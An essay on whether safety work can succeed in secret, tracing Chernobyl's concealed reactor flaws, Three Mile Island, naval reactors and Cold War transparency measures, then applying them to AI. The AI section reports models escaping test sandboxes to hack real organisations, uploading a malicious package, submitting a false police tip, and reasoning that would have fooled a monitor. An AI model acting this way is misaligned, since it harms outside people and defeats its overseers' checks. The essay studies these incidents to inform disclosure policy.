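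The other flaw was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons. Chernobyl's Unit 4 had 211 of them, and most had a 4.5-meter length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator raised a rod, the graphite kept water from filling the space the absorber left. But the graphite was shorter than the 7-meter core, so a fully raised rod left 1.25 meters of water at each end of the graphite. When the rod came back down, the graphite pushed the lower water out of the core, and the reaction there sped up because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The rods moved at 0.4 meters per second, so the graphite took about three seconds to travel the lower 1.25 meters, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

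The effect did little harm when many other rods were already partly inserted, because those rods immediately began absorbing more neutrons. Operators tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, which expresses all the partly inserted rods as an equivalent number of fully inserted ones. Researchers calculated after the accident that with the equivalent of about 30 rods in the core, an emergency stop slowed the reaction strongly. With 15, it removed less than 1β of reactivity in the first six seconds, and with 7, it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. A low margin also made the steam effect larger.

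The operating rules required a shutdown if the rod count fell to 15. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the limit was meant to help them keep power even across a very large core. The reactor's documents contained no warning that with too few rods, the emergency stop could drive the reactor out of control.

### Who knew, and when

Engineers at the first RBMK plant, near Leningrad, began measuring the steam effect in 1973. They found that it rose from slightly below zero to about +5β as the fuel aged. The designers had calculated that a loss of water would add at most 2β of reactivity and then shut the reactor down by itself, so they had not planned for anything worse. Nobody properly explained why the measurements differed from the calculations.

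On November 30, 1975, an accident at Leningrad's Unit 1 released radioactivity. The staff had been running the reactor with far fewer than 15 rods in the core. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, one of the tubes that hold the fuel. But in 1976 the ministry in charge of the design, which also ran the Soviet nuclear weapons program, set up a commission whose members evidently understood that the design was at fault. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted an additional, faster emergency system, but the plants didn't get one until after Chernobyl.

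After the Leningrad accident, the designers decided on richer fuel and better automatic controls, and limits were introduced on the number of control rods. But nobody told the people running the other RBMK plants what had really happened, so Chernobyl's operators received the limits without being told the reason for them.

The chief designer had a remedy for the rod effect as early as February 1977. He proposed that an emergency signal should also drive in the short rods that entered each reactor's core from below. Most RBMK units, including Chernobyl's Unit 4, never received this change.

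In November and December 1983, engineers measured the rod effect directly while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, and Unit 4 at Chernobyl, the reactor that later exploded. On December 23 the Kurchatov Institute called the effect extremely dangerous in a letter. The institute warned that an emergency stop after a drop to half power might speed up the reaction, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It asked for redesigned rods and, until those were ready, a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw.

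The design institute sent its own, much calmer letter on February 2, 1984, which the website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in English translation. The institute's deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov, called the effect "a known phenomenon" and wrote that decisions on it had already been made. The measured increases were small, about 0.03β when 24 emergency rods moved together. He added that nobody had ever seen an increase when all the rods dropped at once, because some were always partway in, which was true of the tests but not of the night of the accident.

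Cherkashov recommended that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least half a meter inside the core. Shteynberg's commission later calculated that this would have allowed a count of only 3 to 5 rods, so the designers knew about the effect but hadn't worked out how bad it could get.

The mailing list identified several of the institutes only by post-box numbers, a Soviet practice for hiding the names of secret organizations. It also included the directors of four RBMK plants, among them Viktor Bryukhanov of Chernobyl. So the warning reached the plant's management, at least officially. But nobody changed the operating procedures or explained the effect to the control-room staff.

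### Eight rods on the night of the accident

On April 25, 1986, the staff of Unit 4 were preparing to test whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They planned to run the test with the reactor producing at least 700 megawatts of heat, about a fifth of full power. At 12:28 a.m. on April 26, power dropped to 30 megawatts, for reasons that remain unclear. Xenon, a neutron-absorbing by-product of the reaction, was also building up in the core. The operators withdrew more control rods to raise the power again. They reached only 200 megawatts but went ahead with the test anyway.

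At 1:22:30 the core contained the equivalent of 8 rods, against the required minimum of 15. Engineers at another plant calculated the figure of 8 after the accident, from data on a magnetic tape. The operators probably didn't know it. The equipment that worked out the count stood about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to complete a full round of measurements.

The test began at 1:23:04. Shteynberg's commission found that for the next half minute, the instruments recorded nothing that required anyone to intervene. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency stop button, and the commission could not establish why. Three seconds later, alarms showed that power was rising too fast. Six seconds after that, an alarm indicated that a fuel channel had burst.

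This sequence is uncertain. The IAEA's advisers thought that steam had probably added some power as the pumps slowed and that the falling rods were probably decisive.

Better information might have led the operators to take the 15-rod rule more seriously. They knew the rule but had already broken it, running for about six hours the previous morning with fewer rods and without harm, and they did not know that their emergency stop depended on it. They also did not know that once the count fell too low, shutting the reactor down, as the rules required, could destroy it. The commission suspected that from about 12:30 a.m. nobody could have used the emergency stop without damaging the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. An operator who understood the problem might have tried inserting the short rods from below before pressing the button.

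### Two reports on one accident

Soviet scientists presented their account of the accident to foreign experts in Vienna in August 1986. The IAEA's advisers relied on it for their *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. They praised the presentation as "frank and open" and stressed that the operators had violated basic rules. Six years later, in INSAG-7, they withdrew several of their charges against the operators.

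| Issue | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Procedures restricted it | No rule forbade it before the accident |
| Minimum number of rods | 30 | 15 at the time; 30 came later |
| Disabling the emergency cooling | Broke the rules | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Removed a step that would have saved the reactor | Rules required it at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
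| Emergency stop | Too weak, because operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods | Probably made the surge much worse |

The advisers wrote that INSAG-1 would have been different if the Soviet experts had revealed the features of the rods in 1986. On May 1 of that year, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who headed a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, blaming the rods and the steam effect, not the staff. He also wrote to the country's leaders on May 9. In June, Aleksandrov, whose institute had been responsible for the science behind the reactor, chaired two meetings of an official scientific council that reduced the causes to staff errors.

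The concealment was only partial. The Soviet report admitted the steam effect, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* described before the Vienna meeting opened. Soviet experts also shared data on the rods' arrangement and the power distribution. When some foreign analysts tried to reproduce the explosion from these data, steam alone did not seem to be enough, so they looked for another cause and identified the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in 1987.

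INSAG-7 still described the operators' critical actions as "most ill judged", above all the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one they had planned for. Anatoly Dyatlov's *How it was* (1991) attributed the accident entirely to the reactor's design. Dyatlov had been the senior officer on duty and had spent several years in prison for his part, so he had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the changes in the table support much of his complaint.

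### How much of the blame belongs to secrecy

Secrecy explains why the operators did not know about the reactor's two flaws better than it explains why the designers did not fix them. The designers knew about both, so a full account also has to include money, habit and weak supervision.

Cost had influenced the reactor's design from the start. A 1965 draft design had 68 emergency rods, absorbers long enough to cover the whole core, and fuel enriched to 2 percent. The final design for the first RBMKs had 21 emergency rods, shorter absorbers, and fuel enriched to 1.8 percent. The designers also wanted to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel, which made the steam effect worse. Officials compared three reactor types for Chernobyl and chose the RBMK, which ranked last on engineering and economic grounds, because its equipment was easier to get.

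Supervision was weak because the supervisors weren't independent. Until 1984, the nuclear safety regulator belonged to the ministry that oversaw the reactor's design. Soviet rules of 1974 required designers to list every departure from the safety standards and have the regulator approve it. The designers of Unit 4 listed none, and the authorities approved the plans in 1975. Shteynberg's commission later found many departures.

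Neglect also played a part. The chief designer told the plants that he would correct the rods but did not. Many specialists seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. Some of the knowledge did not yet exist, because Soviet computers were poor and good three-dimensional models of the reactor became available only shortly before the accident.

The speed of the repairs suggests that ignorance had not been the main obstacle to making them. Less than a month and a half after the explosion, the authorities announced measures that included more absorbers in the core, a minimum of 30 control rods, and a stop that kept raised rods 1.2 meters inside the core. Engineers had proposed several of the eventual fixes years earlier.

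Still, secrecy probably helped the neglect to last. A designer who has privately accepted a flaw is under little pressure to fix it if no outsider knows about it. Foreign analysts who had never run an RBMK worked out the rod effect soon after they received the data. The IAEA's advisers thought that an independent review would surely have exposed the defects, and that acting on it would have done much to prevent the accident. For that to happen, the Soviet Union would have had to let independent reviewers see the design and give them enough power to insist on changes.

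### A warning that got lost in an open system

Safety warnings also get lost even when nobody classifies them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped through it. Pressure in the system fell, but the water level rose in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. The operators took the rising level to mean that the reactor had enough water and wrongly cut back the emergency pumps that were adding more. No serious harm followed, because the plant was running at only 9 percent of full power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

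The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, both investigated the failure. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later found that neither had sent other plants any guidance for operators. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had warned in an internal memo that the same failure at full power could damage the core.

On March 28, 1979, more than a year after his memo, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor came from the same manufacturer and was running at nearly full power. The operators there also trusted the rising water level and cut back the emergency pumps. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The building around the reactor contained most of the radioactivity.

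The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island described a serious lack of communication within and among the companies, and a similar problem at the regulator. People who understood the danger did not get the information to the operators who needed it, much as at Chernobyl. No spy or rival power played any part in this failure. Because it happened in the United States, Soviet secrecy cannot be the whole explanation for Chernobyl.

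The two countries differed more in what they did afterward. The president's commission published its findings, including the Davis-Besse story, within seven months of the accident. By the end of 1979 American operators had set up an institute to collect reports of mishaps and send the lessons to every plant. The Soviet Union hid the real causes of the Leningrad accident for more than a decade, and Shteynberg's commission did not report on Chernobyl until 1991.

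However, publication alone did not spread the American lessons very far. Soviet engineers could read about Three Mile Island, and some did, but Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the accident's lessons about operator training and learning from earlier mishaps.

Comparing two accidents can't show how much secrecy adds to the risk, and the reactors were also very different. In American plants of this type, the nuclear reaction did not speed up when the water boiled, and the containment buildings were strong, so an equally bad failure of communication did far less damage.

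### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

After Chernobyl, companies and state agencies that ran nuclear plants had good reason to care about each other's mistakes, because an accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which opened regional centers in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. The Institution of Chemical Engineers lists closer collaboration between East and West among the results of the disaster, along with a common international scale for rating nuclear accidents.

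Members send each other reports of mishaps and visit each other's plants. The association later added peer reviews, in which a team of engineers from other operators spends weeks at a plant looking for weaknesses. Most of this material is confidential, so operators can admit a mistake to colleagues abroad without seeing it in the newspapers, but the public has to trust them to act on what they learn.

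The association could do this during the Cold War partly because it dealt with civilian power stations, not weapons. Its members could warn each other about a valve or a control rod without revealing how to make a bomb.

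## Whether AI safety work can be done in secret

AI companies can't separate safety warnings from military secrets as easily as the operators of nuclear power stations can. The same model may write software for customers and break into other people's networks, so a report on how it misbehaved also reveals some of what it can do. Still, AI companies learned a lot about dangerous behavior in 2026 because they published incident reports, let outsiders test their models and repeated their own experiments. Employees who speak up also provide warnings. Classification would damage some of these channels much more than others.

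### How one incident report led to others

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered its systems. The announcement did not name OpenAI, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. They had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

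Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Without OpenAI's report, these incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August Meta became the third large lab to disclose such a breach.

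If OpenAI's test had been classified, the company could still have warned cleared staff at other labs. But an official would have had to decide who needed the warning, and nobody knew that Anthropic needed it until Anthropic searched its records. Compartmentalization works less well for a safety warning than for a blueprint, which only a few known people need.

Voluntary disclosure also has gaps. In May, Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached the company, according to a report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

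### Outside testers and repeated experiments

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to investigate, Anthropic's staff found a set of runs that the company's July search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Preparing for the outside review exposed the gap in Anthropic's search before METR reported anything.

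In 9 of 43 runs of the British AI Security Institute's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its report on August 4, and Anthropic followed with a detailed study in October.

A classified program can give testers clearances, but foreign testers are harder to include. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The administration reportedly wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). That concern is reasonable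 for models that can hack, but the request delays testers who had just found a serious problem.

Repeating an experiment can also overturn the first explanation of an accident. In July Anthropic called its three incidents closer to operational failures than to bad behavior by the models, whose output had described the internet as simulated. Its researchers later reran Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript, changing the evidence about whether the internet was real. Stronger evidence that it was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

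Anthropic's own staff made this correction, so a closed laboratory could have made it too. But the company published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. If the transcript were classified, only cleared researchers could check it.

Secrecy rules put employees who speak up at personal risk. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. California's SB 53 now protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. An employee in a classified program could still take a warning to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but could go to prison for giving it to a newspaper. In a compartmentalized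 project, an employee might also see too little of the work to recognize the danger.

### The false police tip

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed more misbehavior, most of it milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of action on real websites:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form
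- getting around a fee or access token to reach data
- using link-shortening services to escape the limits on a web tool

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On July 18 it submitted a tip saying it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site described no suspect. Bot Mutiny reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

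Claude submitted a false tip through a website, which marked it as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, and that they called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police about nine days later, so most of the delay came from failing to notice the tip rather than hiding it. If more people had read the transcripts, someone might have caught it sooner, and secrecy would reduce the number of readers.

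*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Conrad Stosz, who once led the US government's AI testing center, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### The White House's unpublished framework

While the labs were publishing these reports, the government was keeping its own safety measures private. An executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary process in which companies would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the results as secret safety measures. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic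 and some smaller companies attended a meeting to review them.

The order classifies the process for measuring a model's hacking ability and the threshold for which models the rules cover. It does not classify the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official told Axios that this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that US allies wouldn't know what the framework says either. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

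This secrecy may keep companies from taking part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry fears that firms outside the briefing might not volunteer for reviews they knew so little about. Outside researchers also can't look for mistakes in a test they can't see. A Semafor column compared the process unfavorably with public methods for approving drugs and testing cars, but suggested that the government didn't have much to hide yet. If so, publishing the framework would have done little harm, and outsiders could have helped to improve it.

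### The government's own use of AI

Governments also use AI in diplomacy, intelligence and war, where outsiders can see even less. Pozniak and Sania argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) that in foreign policy "the most consequential deployments are the least visible". States don't want to reveal how they use AI, and commercial contracts discourage developers from describing failures.

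Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of work published since 2018, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers that directly evaluated AI for foreign policy or used a close substitute. Seven of the 12 relied on strategy games such as *Diplomacy*. The small count shows how little public research exists, but it doesn't measure how consequential or visible the deployments are. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments and their suppliers may run classified evaluations.

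Even if each agency tests its AI well in secret, the tests could miss a shared weakness. If several ministries and allied governments rely on the same model, one flaw could mislead all of them at once, and classification makes it hard for anyone to count how many rely on it.

### Secret programs with good safety records

The US Navy provides the best evidence that safety work can succeed in secret. Its reactor designs are classified, yet the Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation since the 1950s without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people. That is the Navy's own account, but a serious release would have been hard to hide for seventy years. The record does not count the loss of the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought that flooding from a broken pipe had probably led to a reactor shutdown that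 left it without enough power to surface.

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's reactor program for more than thirty years and was notorious for rejecting work he thought careless. His successors serve eight-year terms, unusually long for a military post, and answer to both the Navy and the Energy Department. Civilian nuclear safety experts with clearances review new designs. In 2003 the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* cited the program as a model for NASA, partly because its managers insisted on hearing minority opinions.

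The Soviet navy was at least as secretive and had a much worse record. The reactor cooling system on the submarine K-19 failed in 1961, and eight sailors died of radiation within weeks. An explosion during refueling near Vladivostok killed ten people in 1985. The two navies' records suggest that organization and engineering matter more than secrecy.

American nuclear weapons have a more mixed safety history. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical systems, concluded in a secret 1969 memo that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. Sandia's engineers later made the weapons much safer by adding "strong links", which block stray electrical signals, and "weak links", which fail early in a fire and disable the bomb. No American nuclear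 weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion.

But the engineers couldn't make the armed forces act quickly. Sandia warned officials in 1974 about the older weapons on bombers kept ready for takeoff. One of these, a short-range missile called SRAM-A, stayed on the bombers until June 1990, by which time its dangers had become public. Insiders had known about the problem for years, as they had with the flaws in Chernobyl's reactor.

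That same year the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists with clearances, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of nuclear weapons. They reported in December that new three-dimensional computer calculations had shown a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation in some warheads than experts had believed. They also criticized the W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile because its designers had not used an available, less sensitive explosive, and because the warheads sat around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. The panel published an unclassified version of its report, but the government kept the W88's original type of explosive, so even a respected review with full access could not force the change.

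### What AI development lacks

AI labs have some internal checks. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. But no one in AI has Rickover's combination of technical authority, long tenure and independence from the people who want the product. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but it had not asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The government's AI testing center is supposed to be independent within the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

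METR comes closest to a cleared reviewer. For its investigation of the hacking incidents, Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the incident period and to let employees share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. Unlike Drell's panel, which answered to Congress, METR depends on the company's permission. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed shows how much a company can keep from the public.

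Naval reactors also change slowly. Nearly all have used the same basic design since the first nuclear submarine, and a class of ships serves for decades, so a lesson learned on one ship stays useful. The Anthropic incidents involved four models, and by September the company was already comparing them with two newer ones. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and the newer models about 30 percent. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and its checks before release had not indicated misbehavior this serious. A small cleared team would have to keep up with models that change every few months and nobody fully understands.

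Arnold compares AI labs to private nuclear facilities. He would have the government vet and clear everyone working on high-risk models, and independent computer scientists would help decide which models those are. His plan copies the Navy's guards and clearances, but it doesn't create a safety chief who could overrule a lab.

### Findings that help attackers

Some safety findings are dangerous to publish in full. In one of Anthropic's tests, a monitor that read Mythos 5's written reasoning would have missed a malicious upload because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Other labs need to know about this weakness, but the information would also help anyone trying to get past their monitors. Anthropic published the finding, but in its October report it left out the names of the affected organizations, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems.

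The government's secret hacking test has a similar justification. If companies knew the questions, they could train their models to pass or deliberately fail, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worried Washington most. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test but saw none "to hide how the program works". For tests that explore vulnerabilities, Pozniak and Sania suggest that expert panels or researchers in secure facilities could examine the material without publishing it.

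Software companies often set a deadline for keeping a flaw secret. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Deadlines work less well for AI, because a lab may have no reliable fix after 90 days, and a temporary restriction could become permanent. For now, labs mostly decide for themselves what to publish. The Next Web reported that when Anthropic redacted an incident from one of its risk reports, its own model Claude read the missing passage, judged it important and said the company could publish it in some form.

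## Cold War steps that let rivals see more of each other

The United States and the Soviet Union spent much of the Cold War guessing about each other, but they also took steps that reduced the guesswork. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures, which let rivals check or correct their fears without limiting their forces. Some were only statements, which a suspicious government could dismiss, while others let the rival look for itself.

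### Telling the rival

By the spring of 1944, Niels Bohr believed the atomic bomb would lead to an arms race unless the Allies told the Soviet Union about it before they used it. He wanted them to reveal the project's existence, but not how to build a bomb. Churchill rejected the idea in May. Roosevelt was more receptive in August, but in September he and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". In July 1945 President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Soviet spies had already told Stalin much more, so he mainly learned that his allies were hiding the bomb from him.

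Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) again argued that only "full mutual openness" could create confidence. No Russian edition appeared until 1985, according to Suvorov's *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (1985).

The American government published a good deal about the bomb once it had used it. On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth (1945). The Smyth Report, as it became known, described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and explained how a chain reaction works. Smyth acknowledged in the preface that secrecy had affected the report's content and emphasis. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* points out that the physics was relatively simple.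 The harder work was in chemistry, engineering and metallurgy, which Smyth mostly left out.

The Smyth report revealed what the Americans could do but kept most of their methods secret. Soviet engineers still found it useful, and the Soviet government printed about 30,000 copies in Russian. The translators restored a remark about a by-product that can shut down a reactor, which the Americans had cut from a later edition. The report did not slow the Soviet bomb project, but Smyth had written it for Americans, and Stalin would have hurried after Hiroshima anyway.

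In August 1955, about 1,400 delegates from 73 countries met in Geneva to discuss peaceful uses of atomic energy. Physicists from several countries compared their secret measurements of how readily uranium and plutonium absorb neutrons. The results agreed closely, which meant that each government had been hiding facts the others already had.

In 1958, the American, British and Soviet governments released most of their research on fusion, the process that powers the sun, for a second Geneva conference. All three had tried to hold very hot gas in place with magnets, but it kept escaping. Ten years later, Soviet physicists reported far better results from a machine called a tokamak. Western colleagues doubted them, so the Soviets invited a British team to Moscow with its own laser equipment. In 1969 the British confirmed the reported temperatures, and American laboratories soon began building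 tokamaks. The Soviets could let foreigners test their claim because nobody expected this kind of research to produce a weapon soon.

The Pugwash meetings dealt with weapons directly. The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear war. Two years later, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village, and the meetings have continued since. Participants could try out ideas that their governments weren't ready to propose. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to catch secret nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered to accept a few that December, but the two governments couldn't agree on how many inspections should go with them, and the 1963 test ban didn't cover underground tests.

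Such meetings could also mislead. In October 1989, American scientists met at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons, according to minutes by the National Academy of Sciences (1989). Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the institute's director has since said it was one of five Academy of Sciences institutes chosen to carry out secret decrees on "biosecurity". Those decrees were the basis for the largest biological weapons program in history.

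### Explaining an alarming event

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow.

Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, American carriers launched planes toward the fighting. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the planes were only going to investigate. Soviet forces nearby could compare that message with what the planes did.

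The hotline let leaders explain what their rival could already see. It did not reveal anything hidden, and a leader could lie over it as easily as in a letter.

### Letting the rival look

President Eisenhower proposed much more in July 1955 with a plan called Open Skies. The two countries would exchange blueprints of their military bases and let each other's planes photograph them. Khrushchev called it an espionage plot. The exchange would also have been uneven, because Soviet officials could already learn a lot about the United States from newspapers and maps, while secrecy hid how weak Soviet long-range forces were.

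Satellites soon photographed rival territory without permission, and their pictures ended American fears of a missile gap. In 1962 the Soviet Union asked the United Nations to ban spying from space, but it dropped the demand once its own satellites were working. In the arms agreements of May 1972, the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered spy satellites without naming them. They also promised not to deliberately hide their weapons from these systems.

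The arrangement let each government count the other's missile silos, and it exposed some cheating. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where one of the 1972 treaties prohibited it. Moscow insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989.

Satellite photographs show tanks but not why they are moving, and a large exercise can look like the start of an invasion. Thirty-five countries, including nearly all of Europe, agreed in Helsinki in 1975 to announce exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. A secret American cable, since published (State Department, 2014), suggested that the first two exercises the Soviet Union announced might have been well below that size. If so, Moscow didn't have to announce them and may have done so to improve its record.

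The same countries agreed on stricter rules in Stockholm in September 1986. They had to announce most land exercises of 13,000 troops or more at least 42 days ahead, and invite observers to those of 17,000 or more. A country that suspected an unannounced exercise could send inspectors, and the host could not refuse them unless it had already accepted three inspections that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspections of conventional forces deep in its territory. Lars-Erik Lundin writes that military leaders in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had resisted the idea. He considers the principle more important than the few inspections themselves.

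The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact invited Western observers to nine large exercises in 1987, more than in the previous ten years combined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). That August, American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk. But Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, cites complaints that Soviet units used different names during exercises, which made it harder for observers to tell which troops they were watching.

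Open Skies finally became a treaty in March 1992. Members could fly unarmed planes over each other's whole territory, with the host's officials on board, and any member could buy the pictures. The treaty took effect in 2002, and members flew more than 1,500 flights under it. American satellites took sharper photographs, so the flights helped countries without satellites the most.

### The biological weapons ban that nobody could check

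On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The government destroyed its stocks while American and foreign reporters watched. In August 1972 it let the Soviet health minister and three colleagues visit former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers. The minister complained that the visit was superficial.

By then both countries had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits making or keeping such weapons. The original British draft included inspections and a ban on research, but Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed both. Moscow would not have considered inspections at the time, according to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019).

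The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own program a few months before it signed. The program grew to between 40 and 50 facilities and a testing island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make, together, thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. A nominally civilian organization, Biopreparat, concealed part of the work.

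Many of the people involved thought the Americans were doing the same. Ken Alibek, a former senior Biopreparat official, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard*, "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." He and his colleagues noticed that a small army medical unit at Fort Detrick was growing and had hired former weapons scientists. They concluded that it was a front, like Biopreparat. Soviet spies never found an American program, but Soviet officials could explain this by supposing that the work had moved to companies and universities.

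The United States made this suspicion worse. Since 1965 the FBI and the army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret weapons program was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year.

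Accounts differ on how much the deception mattered. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, which suggests that the deception may have fueled the Soviet program and that the Soviets increased anthrax production because they wrongly thought the Americans had. In 2014, however, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He also found no mention of it in the Communist Party documents he had seen, which dated from 1986 to 1992.

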